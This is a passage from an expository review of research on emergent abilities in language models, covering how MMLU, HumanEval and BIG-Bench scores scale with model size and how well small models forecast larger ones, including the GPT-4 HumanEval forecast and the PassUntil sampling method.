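The finding has two limits. First, the value of 2.2 has no general meaning, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and Patel and colleagues found in 2026 that web-text loss correlates only weakly with reasoning scores, which shows how unreliable comparisons across unrelated models can be. Second, Du and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy is flat until loss falls to 2.2 and then rises gradually, rather than jumping. They could also have missed a very slow earlier rise, because the sampling error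 at the guessing level is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and about 1.2 on C-Eval, which has 1,346.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can hide a lot of movement. Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo looked for it in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, presented in 2025. They ran 56 public models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty, which they defined by how well the models below the jump did on each question. Their smooth metric was a variant of the Brier score that looks only at the right option:

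score = −(1 − p)²

Here p is the probability the model gives the right option, divided by the total probability it gives all the listed options. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this score does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

Below the jump, the groups moved in opposite directions. On the hardest questions, scores got worse as models grew and then recovered, which gives a U-shaped curve. On the easiest, they got better, then worse, then better again. The final improvement on easy questions began at roughly the size where overall accuracy took off. The following made-up figures show how this can produce a jump in a four-option test that is half easy and half hard:

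| Model | Accuracy on easy half | Accuracy on hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 24% | 37% |
| 5 (largest) | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The overall score of the first three models is exactly what guessing would give, although none of them answers at random.

Wu and Lo explain the decline on hard questions by a plausible but wrong shortcut that somewhat larger models learn first. One MMLU question asks how, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question didn't contain the word "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to *deep double descent*, in which a network's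 errors fall, rise and fall again as it grows.

Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. A question counts as easy if small models favored the right option, even by chance. One question in the easiest group asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy. Small models gave a probability of 0.44 to the first option, 90%. If chance put some questions in the easy group and others in the hard group, performance on the two groups should converge as models change, even without a shortcut or double descent.

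Wu and Lo found similar opposing trends on five BIG-Bench tasks, but they caution that some emergent tasks may not show them. Under the smooth metric, the average scores of their 56 models still rise sharply on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic but improve smoothly on Persian question answering. The MMLU result agrees with that of Du and colleagues, who used different models and plotted performance against compute. The average MMLU score therefore does start to improve only in larger models, though performance on individual questions may still change with scale among the smaller ones.

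### Wrong options and the difficulty of forecasting

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose three models of increasing size give the right option probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. If the only other option gets 0.01, 0.06 and 0.05, the right option's share is 67%, 40% and 62%, so the middle model answers wrongly and the other two answer correctly. Converting the shares to right-or-wrong marks further weakens the link with compute.

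Schaeffer and colleagues ranked the scores by how closely they correlated with compute. The log probability of the right option ranked first, the Brier score second to last, and accuracy last. This ranking held in 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic that they checked, depending on the type of correlation. This result qualifies their 2023 paper, which described performance under continuous metrics as smooth and predictable.

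Wu and Lo tried to forecast the jumps with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. Using only models below the jump, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged the two curves, and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the steep rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. The result is promising, but it is closer to a reconstruction than a forecast, because they chose the curve shapes after seeing how easy and hard questions behave and located the jump by eye.

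Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto ran a stricter test in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They suspected that earlier plots had too few models, since a steep but smooth curve can look broken when it is drawn from five points spread over many orders of magnitude. They collected 77 public models from 21 families and summarized each model's results on eight common benchmarks in three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation. Within each family, the main number rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. They could therefore place every model on one scale, the compute that a model in Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it.

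Ruan and colleagues then fitted a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve, to weaker models' results on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and used the fit to predict stronger models' results. The table gives the typical error of those predictions with raw compute and with the combined scale, calculated from the published mean squared errors. The last column gives the increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute that takes a model from 10% to 90%, calculated from the slopes of the fitted curves.

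| Task | Error using raw compute | Error using combined scale | Compute from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 points | 6 points | 160-fold |
| Persian question answering | 14 points | 6 points | 80-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points | 95-fold |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points | 6-fold |

The predictions are better evidence than the fit, because a sigmoid is smooth whatever data it is fitted to. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta. The curves still predicted the scores well.

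With enough models to fill in the curve, three of the four jumps vanish even under the original scoring, and the improvement spreads over an 80-fold to 160-fold increase in compute. Persian question answering also appears to improve gradually under Wu and Lo's smooth metric. Three-digit subtraction improved fairly predictably but still steeply, going from mostly wrong to mostly right within a sixfold increase in compute.

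The forecasts are limited in practice because they predict some benchmark scores from others. A developer needs results on the common benchmarks, from the model itself or from smaller models in the same family, before the method can place the model on the scale. MMLU is one of the eight inputs, so the method cannot test whether the jump in MMLU scores was sudden.

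## Writing Python functions: HumanEval from Codex to GPT-4

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it forecast how well the model would write short Python functions. It based the forecast on the results of much smaller models on HumanEval, the benchmark it had released with Codex in 2021. HumanEval scores had already appeared to jump between GPT-3, which solved none of the 164 problems, and Codex, which solved more than a quarter at the first attempt.

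Each problem gives the opening of a Python function, with its name, its inputs and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, which must pass the hidden tests (7.7 per problem on average). Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, already contained solutions to many puzzles. Of the three earlier examples, the easiest is to add 1 to every number in a list, and the hardest is to unscramble text whose letters were rearranged in groups of three.

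Whether a program passes depends on how thorough the tests are. A later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests to each problem, which substantially reduces the number of wrong programs that pass, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The same model can therefore have a lower pass rate on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval.

### GPT-3 and Codex

OpenAI made Codex by further training models from the GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 159 gigabytes of Python code. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each. A GPT model of the same size without the extra training solved none. Because the two models differ in training data and not in size, the contrast is not evidence of a jump with scale.

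Two outside models support this reading. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on general text that included 8% GitHub code. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.6% of the problems with one sample. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, solved 6.4% with one sample and 21.4% with 100. GPT models of similar size stayed near zero even with 100 samples, so extra attempts revealed little hidden ability. Chen and colleagues were also surprised to find that starting from a pre-trained language model made training faster but gave no better final results than training on code from scratch.

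To see the effect of scale, one has to compare models with the same code training. Chen and colleagues published results for eight sizes of Codex:

| Parameters | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
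| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The pass rate rose gradually with model size under the original all-or-nothing score, with no flat stretch or sudden jump. From 25 million parameters upward, each doubling in size added between 2.5 and 3.3 points to pass@1. Chen and colleagues describe both pass@1 and pass@100 as smooth S-shaped curves when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Loss on unseen Python code also fell steadily, by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in size.

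### Why similar text is a poor test of code

Before benchmarks like HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing it with a reference solution, often using BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases. BLEU gives partial credit, which makes it a possible smooth metric for programming. Chen and colleagues tested whether BLEU scores distinguish working programs from broken ones.

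One HumanEval problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The reference solution keeps a number if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. Changing that 1 to a 0 makes the program add even numbers instead but barely changes its text. A correct program that uses a loop and different variable names may share much less text with the reference.

Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for all the programs they sampled from the largest Codex model. Their plots for four randomly chosen problems show heavy overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect programs, and incorrect ones often scored higher. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean that more programs work.

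A smooth metric can still measure an ability badly, as edit distance does in arithmetic. If BLEU rose steadily while the pass rate stayed at zero, the models might only be producing text that looks more like Python. But the experiment compared programs from a single model, so it does not show how BLEU changes with model size.

A model's own probabilities are more informative if they are adjusted for length. When Chen and colleagues picked one program out of many by its average log probability per token, they solved more problems than by picking at random. With a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions, the share solved rose from 37.7% to 44.5%. Picking by total log probability, which favors short programs because every extra token lowers the total, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

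### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast based on the log pass rate. OpenAI trained smaller models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, measured their pass rates, and fitted this formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Here C is training compute, E is the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the data (this k is unrelated to the one in pass@k). As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero and the pass rate approaches 100%.

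OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions for GPT-4 before the model's training ended, using only information available before training. On the third-easiest bucket, the only one OpenAI plotted, GPT-4's result was very close to the prediction. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other buckets were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest bucket.

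A made-up example shows why such a regular law can look like a jump. Suppose every problem has the same pass rate p, and −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in compute:

| Relative compute | −ln p | Pass rate | Expected number solved out of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.8% | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 13.5% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 60 |

The pass rate rises 55-fold in the first step, about sevenfold in the second and less than threefold in the third. On a linear axis, though, the ability would seem to appear only with the last two models, and with one sample per problem the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. The law appears as a straight line only if −ln p and compute are both plotted on logarithmic axes.

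### The problems OpenAI left out

A model with a tenth of the smallest model's compute would have a pass rate of about one in 9 million under the same law. No ordinary evaluation could distinguish that rate from zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of samples.

This restriction, together with the omission of the 15 hardest problems, removes the cases where a jump would be most likely. If a small model fails a problem 10,000 times, its pass rate may be one in 9 million and rise steadily with model size, or it may be zero and stay there until a larger model acquires some missing skill. The published forecast does not show which is true. OpenAI only hypothesizes that its law holds for every problem in HumanEval.

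The restriction can also distort the results for the problems that remain. Suppose a model with a pass rate of one in 10,000 gets 1,000 attempts at a problem. About 90% of the time it will fail them all, and the problem will drop out. Otherwise its measured pass rate will be at least one in 1,000, which is at least ten times too high. This would make small models look better than they are and flatten the start of the curve. OpenAI says only that its sample budget was large, so outsiders cannot estimate this effect.

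Averaging can also hide jumps on individual problems. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale. If the buckets were of equal size, each held about 25 problems, enough for sudden gains at different model sizes to blend into a smooth average. The miss on the easiest bucket is less of a concern here because GPT-4 scored below the prediction, and an unforeseen jump would have put it above.

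Newer models solve most of the problems OpenAI left out. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025), the best result for a Qwen3-Coder model is 96.95%, or all but five problems, so the model must have solved at least ten of OpenAI's 15. This does not show whether pass rates on these problems rose gradually or suddenly. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so some of its answers may be in the training data.

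Researchers can try to measure very low pass rates by drawing far more samples, as the next section describes, or by making the problems easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) gave models help, such as part of a worked solution, and fitted a curve to accuracy as a function of scale and the amount of help. It then used the curve to predict larger models' accuracy with no help. Across two maths benchmarks and a broad set of expert questions, this reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The paper did not test the method on code, though HumanEval's reference solutions would make that possible. The method relies on the trend continuing down to zero help, where small models provide no direct check.

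### Averaging before or after taking logarithms

OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate and then averaged. The alternative is to average the pass rates first and take the logarithm of the result. The two can give curves of different shapes, as in this made-up benchmark with one easy and one hard problem:

| Model | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average of −ln p | −ln of average p |
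|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.01% | 4.95 | 1.39 |
| Medium | 50% | 1% | 2.65 | 1.37 |
| Large | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average of the logarithms improves by about 2 at each step. The logarithm of the average barely changes between the small and medium models, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% on one problem hardly affects the average pass rate. It then halves at the next step. OpenAI's measure therefore reflects early progress on hard problems that would barely change the benchmark's headline score. For the same reason, a good forecast of the average log pass rate is not a forecast of the headline score. That score was 67.0% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

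Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a related effect when models made repeated attempts at maths problems. On each problem, −log(pass@k) fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The −log of the average pass@k across problems fell much more slowly, as a power law, because a few very hard problems stayed unsolved after many attempts. A benchmark's curve may therefore have a different shape from the curve of every individual problem in it.

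A team at Apple has tested a law like OpenAI's with averaging first. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is a benchmark's average accuracy and A and α are constants. They predicted the pass@1 of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The average error was 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 1.5 on LBPP, another set of Python problems. On LBPP that is 13% of the score, since the models solved few of its problems.

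Krajewski and colleagues didn't need to drop individual problems, because an average pass rate is above zero as soon as a model solves anything. But they did drop every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, since those results were noisy. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varied by task. Their results support smooth growth once a model can solve some problems, but exclude the range where a jump would begin. When they trained models only on general web text, code performance stayed at chance, much as it had for GPT-3.

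### Scoring the likelihood of a known solution

A model that never writes a working program still assigns some probability to a working program written by someone else. Several groups now use this probability to compare small models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. It then measured how often the small models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model.

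When Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models by accuracy on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, their predictions about the large models were little better than chance. When they scored the small models by the probability of the correct answer instead, about 80% of the predictions were right. They still judged the large models by accuracy, which is the score people care about. On two maths benchmarks, the same change helped only when they also judged the large models by probability.

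*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) scored models by *bits per byte*, the negative log probability of the reference solution divided by its length. It then divided the spread of scores between models by the random variation in one model's score late in training. Switching from pass@1 to bits per byte raised this ratio from 6.1 to 25.1 on HumanEval and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. Rankings of training data based on small models were also correct more often, 96% of the time instead of 74% on HumanEval. But this test scores the small and large models with the same metric, so the improvement shows that small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte well, which is weaker evidence than Magnusson and colleagues provide. The tests for small models in *Olmo 3* (2025) already include a bits-per-byte version of MBPP in 17 programming languages.

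Likelihood can be a misleading way to compare models that were trained differently. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several symbols at once often write better code but have worse bits per byte, so its experiments rely mainly on pass@k. The text on which likelihood is measured also matters. Patel and colleagues found that web-text loss correlated weakly with reasoning scores, and even more weakly with scores on olympiad programming problems, where the rank correlation was 0.25. A learned combination of measures taken on worked solutions reached 0.78, but no single measure was best across all their benchmarks.

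In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (October 2026) applied the idea to larger software tasks. They replayed successful runs by AI coding agents and found the edit after which the tests first passed. They then measured the bits per byte that ten models assigned to that edit before any training as agents. The resulting ranking nearly matched how the models ranked after agent training on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with a correlation of 0.96. For HumanEval scores, the correlation was −0.39. Yu and colleagues warn that two edits can have similar likelihoods even though a single character makes one of them fail, a weakness BLEU shares. They therefore added tests in which the model must choose or write a working edit.

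These studies show that likelihood can rank models before the models solve any problems, but not how the pass rate on a hard problem grows with scale. They therefore leave open what happens on the problems OpenAI left out.

The apparent jump from GPT-3 to Codex vanishes when the models compared have the same training on code, even under the original pass/fail score. For the problems in OpenAI's six buckets, average progress was largely predictable from models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. No one has tested whether performance on the hardest HumanEval problems jumps.

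## Small models sampled up to 100,000 times per problem

A small model that fails a problem thousands of times may still solve it once in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues developed an evaluation method called PassUntil that detects these rare successes through repeated sampling. They used it to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from models with as few as 36 million. On some tasks, the small models improved steadily while an ordinary test would have shown only zeros. On others, progress was gradual but accelerating, which made it hard to forecast.

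### Sampling until an answer passes

For each problem, the evaluator samples one answer at a time, checks it, and stops once r answers have passed. If this takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is

PU = r/K

Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2 and capped K at 10,000 for HumanEval and 100,000 for their other tasks. Easy problems need only a few samples, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones. The method could measure any pass rate above zero if there were no cap, but with a cap of 100,000, a model whose true pass rate is one in 100,000 has about a 37% chance of failing every attempt.

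PassUntil measures success rates more finely without changing what counts as correct. An answer must still pass every test or contain the right string, so the method avoids the objection to edit distance, which is that it gives credit for wrong sums. Measuring only the probability of a reference answer would have left out other correct programs and even other ways of splitting the same text into tokens. For example, the string "123" can be one, two or three tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary.

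In a pilot experiment, Hu and colleagues tested four small public models on questions from two BIG-Bench tasks. In Emoji Movie, the model has to name a film whose plot is told in emojis, and in Date Understanding, it has to work out a date. With 10,000 samples per question, the models solved most of the questions at least once.

When success rates are this low, lucky guesses can be mistaken for ability. An Emoji Movie answer counted as correct if the film's name appeared anywhere in it, and some films' names are common words, such as *It*. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on these films, so Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 questions. They also removed 3 of the 50 date questions because they contained the answer.

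The formula r/K is also biased. It gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable, and this estimate is too high on average. With r = 1, a problem with a true pass rate of one in 1,000 gets an average estimate of about seven in 1,000, because a lucky success on the tenth try gives an estimate of 10%. With r = 2, the average is about twice the true rate. It is unclear how much this bias affected the results. The pass rates published for two example problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests these rates came from a fixed 1,600 samples instead.

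PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice questions, where guessing already succeeds. With four options, sampling would stop after about four answers. Detecting a rise from 25% to 25.001% would take about 2 billion samples just to make the random error as small as the gain. On tasks where guessing never succeeds, 100,000 samples produce one success on average at a pass rate of 0.001%. Pass@k also does not depend on the probabilities of wrong options, as *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out.

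### A law for pass rates

Hu and colleagues derived a formula for how the pass rate should grow. They started from the standard scaling law for loss,

L = cN^(−α) + L₀

where N is the number of parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), c and α are positive constants, and L₀ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. They then made four assumptions:

1. One correct answer is so much more likely than the others that its probability is close to the pass rate.
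2. The loss on each token of that answer follows the scaling law.
3. L₀ is zero for each of these tokens, so a strong enough model would always pass.
4. All the tokens improve at the same rate α.

The model then gives token i a probability of exp(−cᵢN^(−α)). The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, so the exponents add up:

PU = exp(−cN^(−α)), where c = c₁ + c₂ + …

Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

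ln(−ln PU) = ln c − α ln N

A longer answer has a larger c, so success requires a larger model, but the slope of the line stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues used essentially this curve in 2023 to imitate published jumps, and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 has the same form with compute in place of model size.

The assumption that one answer dominates is wrong for code. Hu and colleagues compared −ln PU with the total loss on the reference answer. The two would be equal if no other answer could pass. For Date Understanding, where an answer can take few forms, −ln PU was 0.96 times the loss. For HumanEval, it was 0.22 times the loss. A reference program with a total loss of 50 has a probability of about 2 in 10²², but a ratio of 0.22 implies that about one sample in 60,000 would pass. The law can still hold, because multiplying −ln PU by a constant only changes c.

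### Forecasting the largest model

To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, with about 0.03, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.4 billion parameters. They trained the first series only on code and the second on a mixture that was about two-thirds general text. Every model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, from 0.7 billion tokens for the smallest to 49 billion for the largest. The forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter models used only the six smaller sizes.

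Each forecast was made in two ways. The *dataset-level fit* is a single line through the pass rates averaged over all problems. The *instance-level fit* uses a separate line for each problem and averages the resulting predictions.

| Task (series) | Actual pass rate | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Instance-level forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9.3% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
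| HumanEval (mixed) | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21.3% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9.0% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.2608% | 0.2381% | −8.7% | 0.3112% | +19.3% |

The errors are relative to the actual pass rate. The abstract reports only the smallest of the eight errors, 0.05% on HumanEval. On Emoji Movie, the only one of the three tasks that researchers commonly cite as emergent, the instance-level fit had an error of 19% and did worse than the simpler method.

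The reason for fitting each problem separately is that problems differ so much. Two HumanEval problems show the range:

| Parameters | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 35.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 billion | 56.8% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% |

Averaging the two would hide nearly all the progress on the hard problem. The easy one doesn't follow the law closely either, since its pass rate rises sevenfold between 0.1 and 0.2 billion parameters and then hardly changes at the next size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some problems deviate from the law. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) models how the distribution of pass rates changes with model size and training data, instead of fitting every problem.

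The instance-level fit depends partly on predicted loss, so it doesn't test finer sampling alone. For problems with too few successes to fit a line, Hu and colleagues predicted the large model's loss on the reference answer and converted that loss into a pass rate. They describe this as a practical shortcut that unlimited sampling would make unnecessary. Errors in the predicted loss carry over into the pass rate. Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasts based on loss missed by more than 6% on average, while direct forecasts missed by about 2%. The dataset-level fit uses no loss data, so its errors of 9% to 21% are the fairer measure of what sampling alone achieved.

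The 0.05% match is probably partly luck. Even with 10,000 samples for every HumanEval problem, the most the cap allowed, random variation could shift a score of 6% by up to about 0.3% of its value. Each series also had only one model of each size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), some of the smallest models learned to continue a simple repeated pattern and others of the same size never did, depending only on the random numbers used to start training.

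The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times the compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Because the training data grew with model size, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Krajewski and colleagues provide the closest later test at a larger scale. When they replaced compute in their law with separate terms for model size and training data, the relative error across benchmarks was 6.4%. They also extended the law to pass@k and found that extra samples help more when a model was trained with more compute. But their main forecasts left out scores close to chance, the range PassUntil was designed for.

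### What the forecasts show about jumps

On HumanEval, the smallest model trained on code had a pass rate of about one in 10,000, so it would almost certainly have scored zero with one answer per problem. Measured with PassUntil, the pass rate rises steadily to 6% as models get larger, with no sudden jump. This is good evidence that small models can improve gradually on HumanEval while still scoring zero, although Codex's scores had already risen smoothly with model size.

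The evidence on Emoji Movie is less complete. The largest model passed only 0.26% of the time, so it would probably have scored zero on an ordinary test with one answer to each of the 41 questions. The experiment therefore covers only the part of the curve that used to look flat. That part does slope upward, but no model in the experiment was large enough to reach the steep part.

This gap seems to matter, because the fitted formulas for Emoji Movie and Date Understanding give pass rates of only about 3% to 7% when extended to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. For larger models in the same series to do much better, progress would have to speed up beyond the range of the experiment.

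### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues did find tasks on which progress speeds up. They tested the second series on "unnatural in-context learning", a group of eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must learn an odd pattern from four examples in the prompt. In one task it must rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and in another the minus sign means plus, so 10 − 10 = 20. Others ask the model to copy or reverse a list of letters. Each task had 20 questions, and an output counted as correct if it contained the exact answer.

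They sorted the results by the shape of ln(−ln PU) plotted against ln N. A straight line means that the task follows the law. If the line flattens out, progress is slower than the law implies, which they call *sub-scaling*. If it falls ever more steeply, progress is faster, which they call *super-scaling* or *accelerated emergence*. The made-up pass rates below show all three, with each model larger than the last by the same factor:

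| Model | Sub-scaling | On the law | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 22% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 37% | 37% | 37% |

In accelerated emergence, the pass rate rises at every step, so it is not a sudden jump. But fitting the law to the first two models in the last column would give predictions of about 1% for the third and 4% for the fourth.

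By this definition, five of the eight tasks showed accelerated emergence. According to the appendix, however, larger models tended to do worse on the arithmetic task, and progress slowed slightly on one of the reversal tasks.

Some of the acceleration may come from the method. The double logarithm magnifies differences near 100%, so a rise from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 0.005% to 37%. Pass rates on the date-rewriting and copying tasks come close to 100%. PassUntil measures very low pass rates well, but it is unreliable near 100% because a model that nearly always succeeds reaches r passes without a single failure.

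Averaging over questions can also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose −ln PU halves at each step on two questions, starting from 0.125 on an easy one and 4 on a hard one. If we average the two pass rates first, −ln of the average falls by 22%, then 35%, then 43%, even though the fall on each question is a constant 50%. Hu and colleagues used only the dataset-level fit on these tasks, reasoning that each task tests a single skill and its questions are probably about equally hard. They did not publish the per-question pass rates that would confirm this.

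### Tasks that stayed at zero

On the other three tasks, one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 samples per question. When a model fails every sample on all 20 questions, its average pass rate is probably below 1.5 in a million. As with the HumanEval problems that OpenAI left out, the rate could be tiny or exactly zero.

Statistical methods can predict pass rates at large sample counts from far fewer samples. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) always draw the next sample from the problem with the fewest successes so far. They then assume that pass rates across the benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the results. On maths problems, programming contests and harmful requests, they used at most 10,000 samples in total to predict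 the pass rate at 10,000 samples per problem. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, some of which gave predictions above 100%.

However, such an estimate for very rare successes depends on the assumed curve. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that when an evaluation draws the same number of samples, n, from every problem, the results determine only n summary numbers of the distribution of pass rates (its mean, its spread and so on), however many problems the benchmark has. Many distributions share those numbers but differ in how often the rarest successes occur. Extrapolation therefore can't show whether the small models' pass rates on the three tasks were really zero.

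### Why many steps should slow progress down

Hu and colleagues proved that, under their law, the compounding of errors over many steps cannot produce accelerated emergence. Suppose each step i has a pass rate of exp(−cᵢN^(−αᵢ)), and the task succeeds only if every step does. Then

−ln PU = c₁N^(−α₁) + c₂N^(−α₂) + …

As models grow, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest, leaving the steps that improve slowly. The overall rate of progress is a weighted average of the αᵢ, and the weights shift toward the smallest αᵢ. Progress therefore slows relative to the law, unless all the steps improve at the same rate and the task follows the law exactly.

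For example, two steps might both start with −ln PU = 4. Each increase in size reduces this value to a quarter on one step and to a half on the other, so the total across both steps is 8, then 3, 1.25 and 0.56. The total falls by 63% at the first increase, 58% at the second and 55% at the third, approaching the slower step's rate of 50%.

The theorem is compatible with the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues that compounding errors can make gradual progress look like a jump. Progress on a task that follows the law exactly can still look like a jump on an ordinary graph, and the law itself comes from multiplying token probabilities. The theorem rules out compounding only as the cause of progress that is faster than the law. It also suggests that the law is a special case even for single answers, because an answer whose tokens improve at different rates should show sub-scaling.

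All of this depends on each step following the law, which Hu and colleagues did not measure for any task. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that final-answer scoring doesn't explain why the intermediate steps begin to improve. They suggested that the number of layers a network needs might grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential steps in the task. A network with too few layers would then fail however well it handled each step separately. In these experiments, larger models also had more layers, from 12 in the smallest to 36 in the largest.

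### Several circuits for one task

The explanation that Hu and colleagues prefer is that a model may contain several *circuits*, groups of internal components that carry out a particular computation, each able to do the same task. If each circuit follows the law and the best one determines the result, then

ln(−ln PU) = the smallest of (ln cᵢ − αᵢ ln N)

Each circuit can be plotted as a straight line on a graph, and the model follows whichever line is lowest. A small model might use a circuit that works acceptably at first but improves slowly. In larger models, a circuit that starts worse but improves faster takes over, so the line the model follows becomes steeper.

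The idea comes from research on *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule. One explanation is that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extends this explanation to emergent abilities, but is presented as a preliminary study.

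Hu and colleagues fitted a version with two circuits, in which one gradually takes over from the other. It matched the scores on the unnatural tasks better than the law did, but this is weak evidence because the two-circuit formula has four adjustable constants, compared with the law's two, and there were at most seven models to fit. Nobody looked inside the models for the circuits. Hu and colleagues call their check superficial and say the underlying mechanism remains unknown. They fitted these curves after measuring all the models, so they did not forecast accelerated emergence.

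If the hypothesis is right, it limits every forecast made from small models. A straight line through their pass rates might describe only the circuit that dominates at that size and not reveal another that will dominate in larger models. Hu and colleagues raise this as a safety concern.

The flat stretches on HumanEval and Emoji Movie both disappear under finer measurement. A short-range forecast for HumanEval was roughly right, but the later steep rise on Emoji Movie is untested. On the five unnatural tasks classed as accelerated, performance improves gradually at an increasing rate rather than appearing suddenly, though this finding is based on only 20 questions per task and models no larger than 2.4 billion parameters. The three tasks on which small models never succeeded remain untested.

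## Grade-school maths and chain-of-thought prompting

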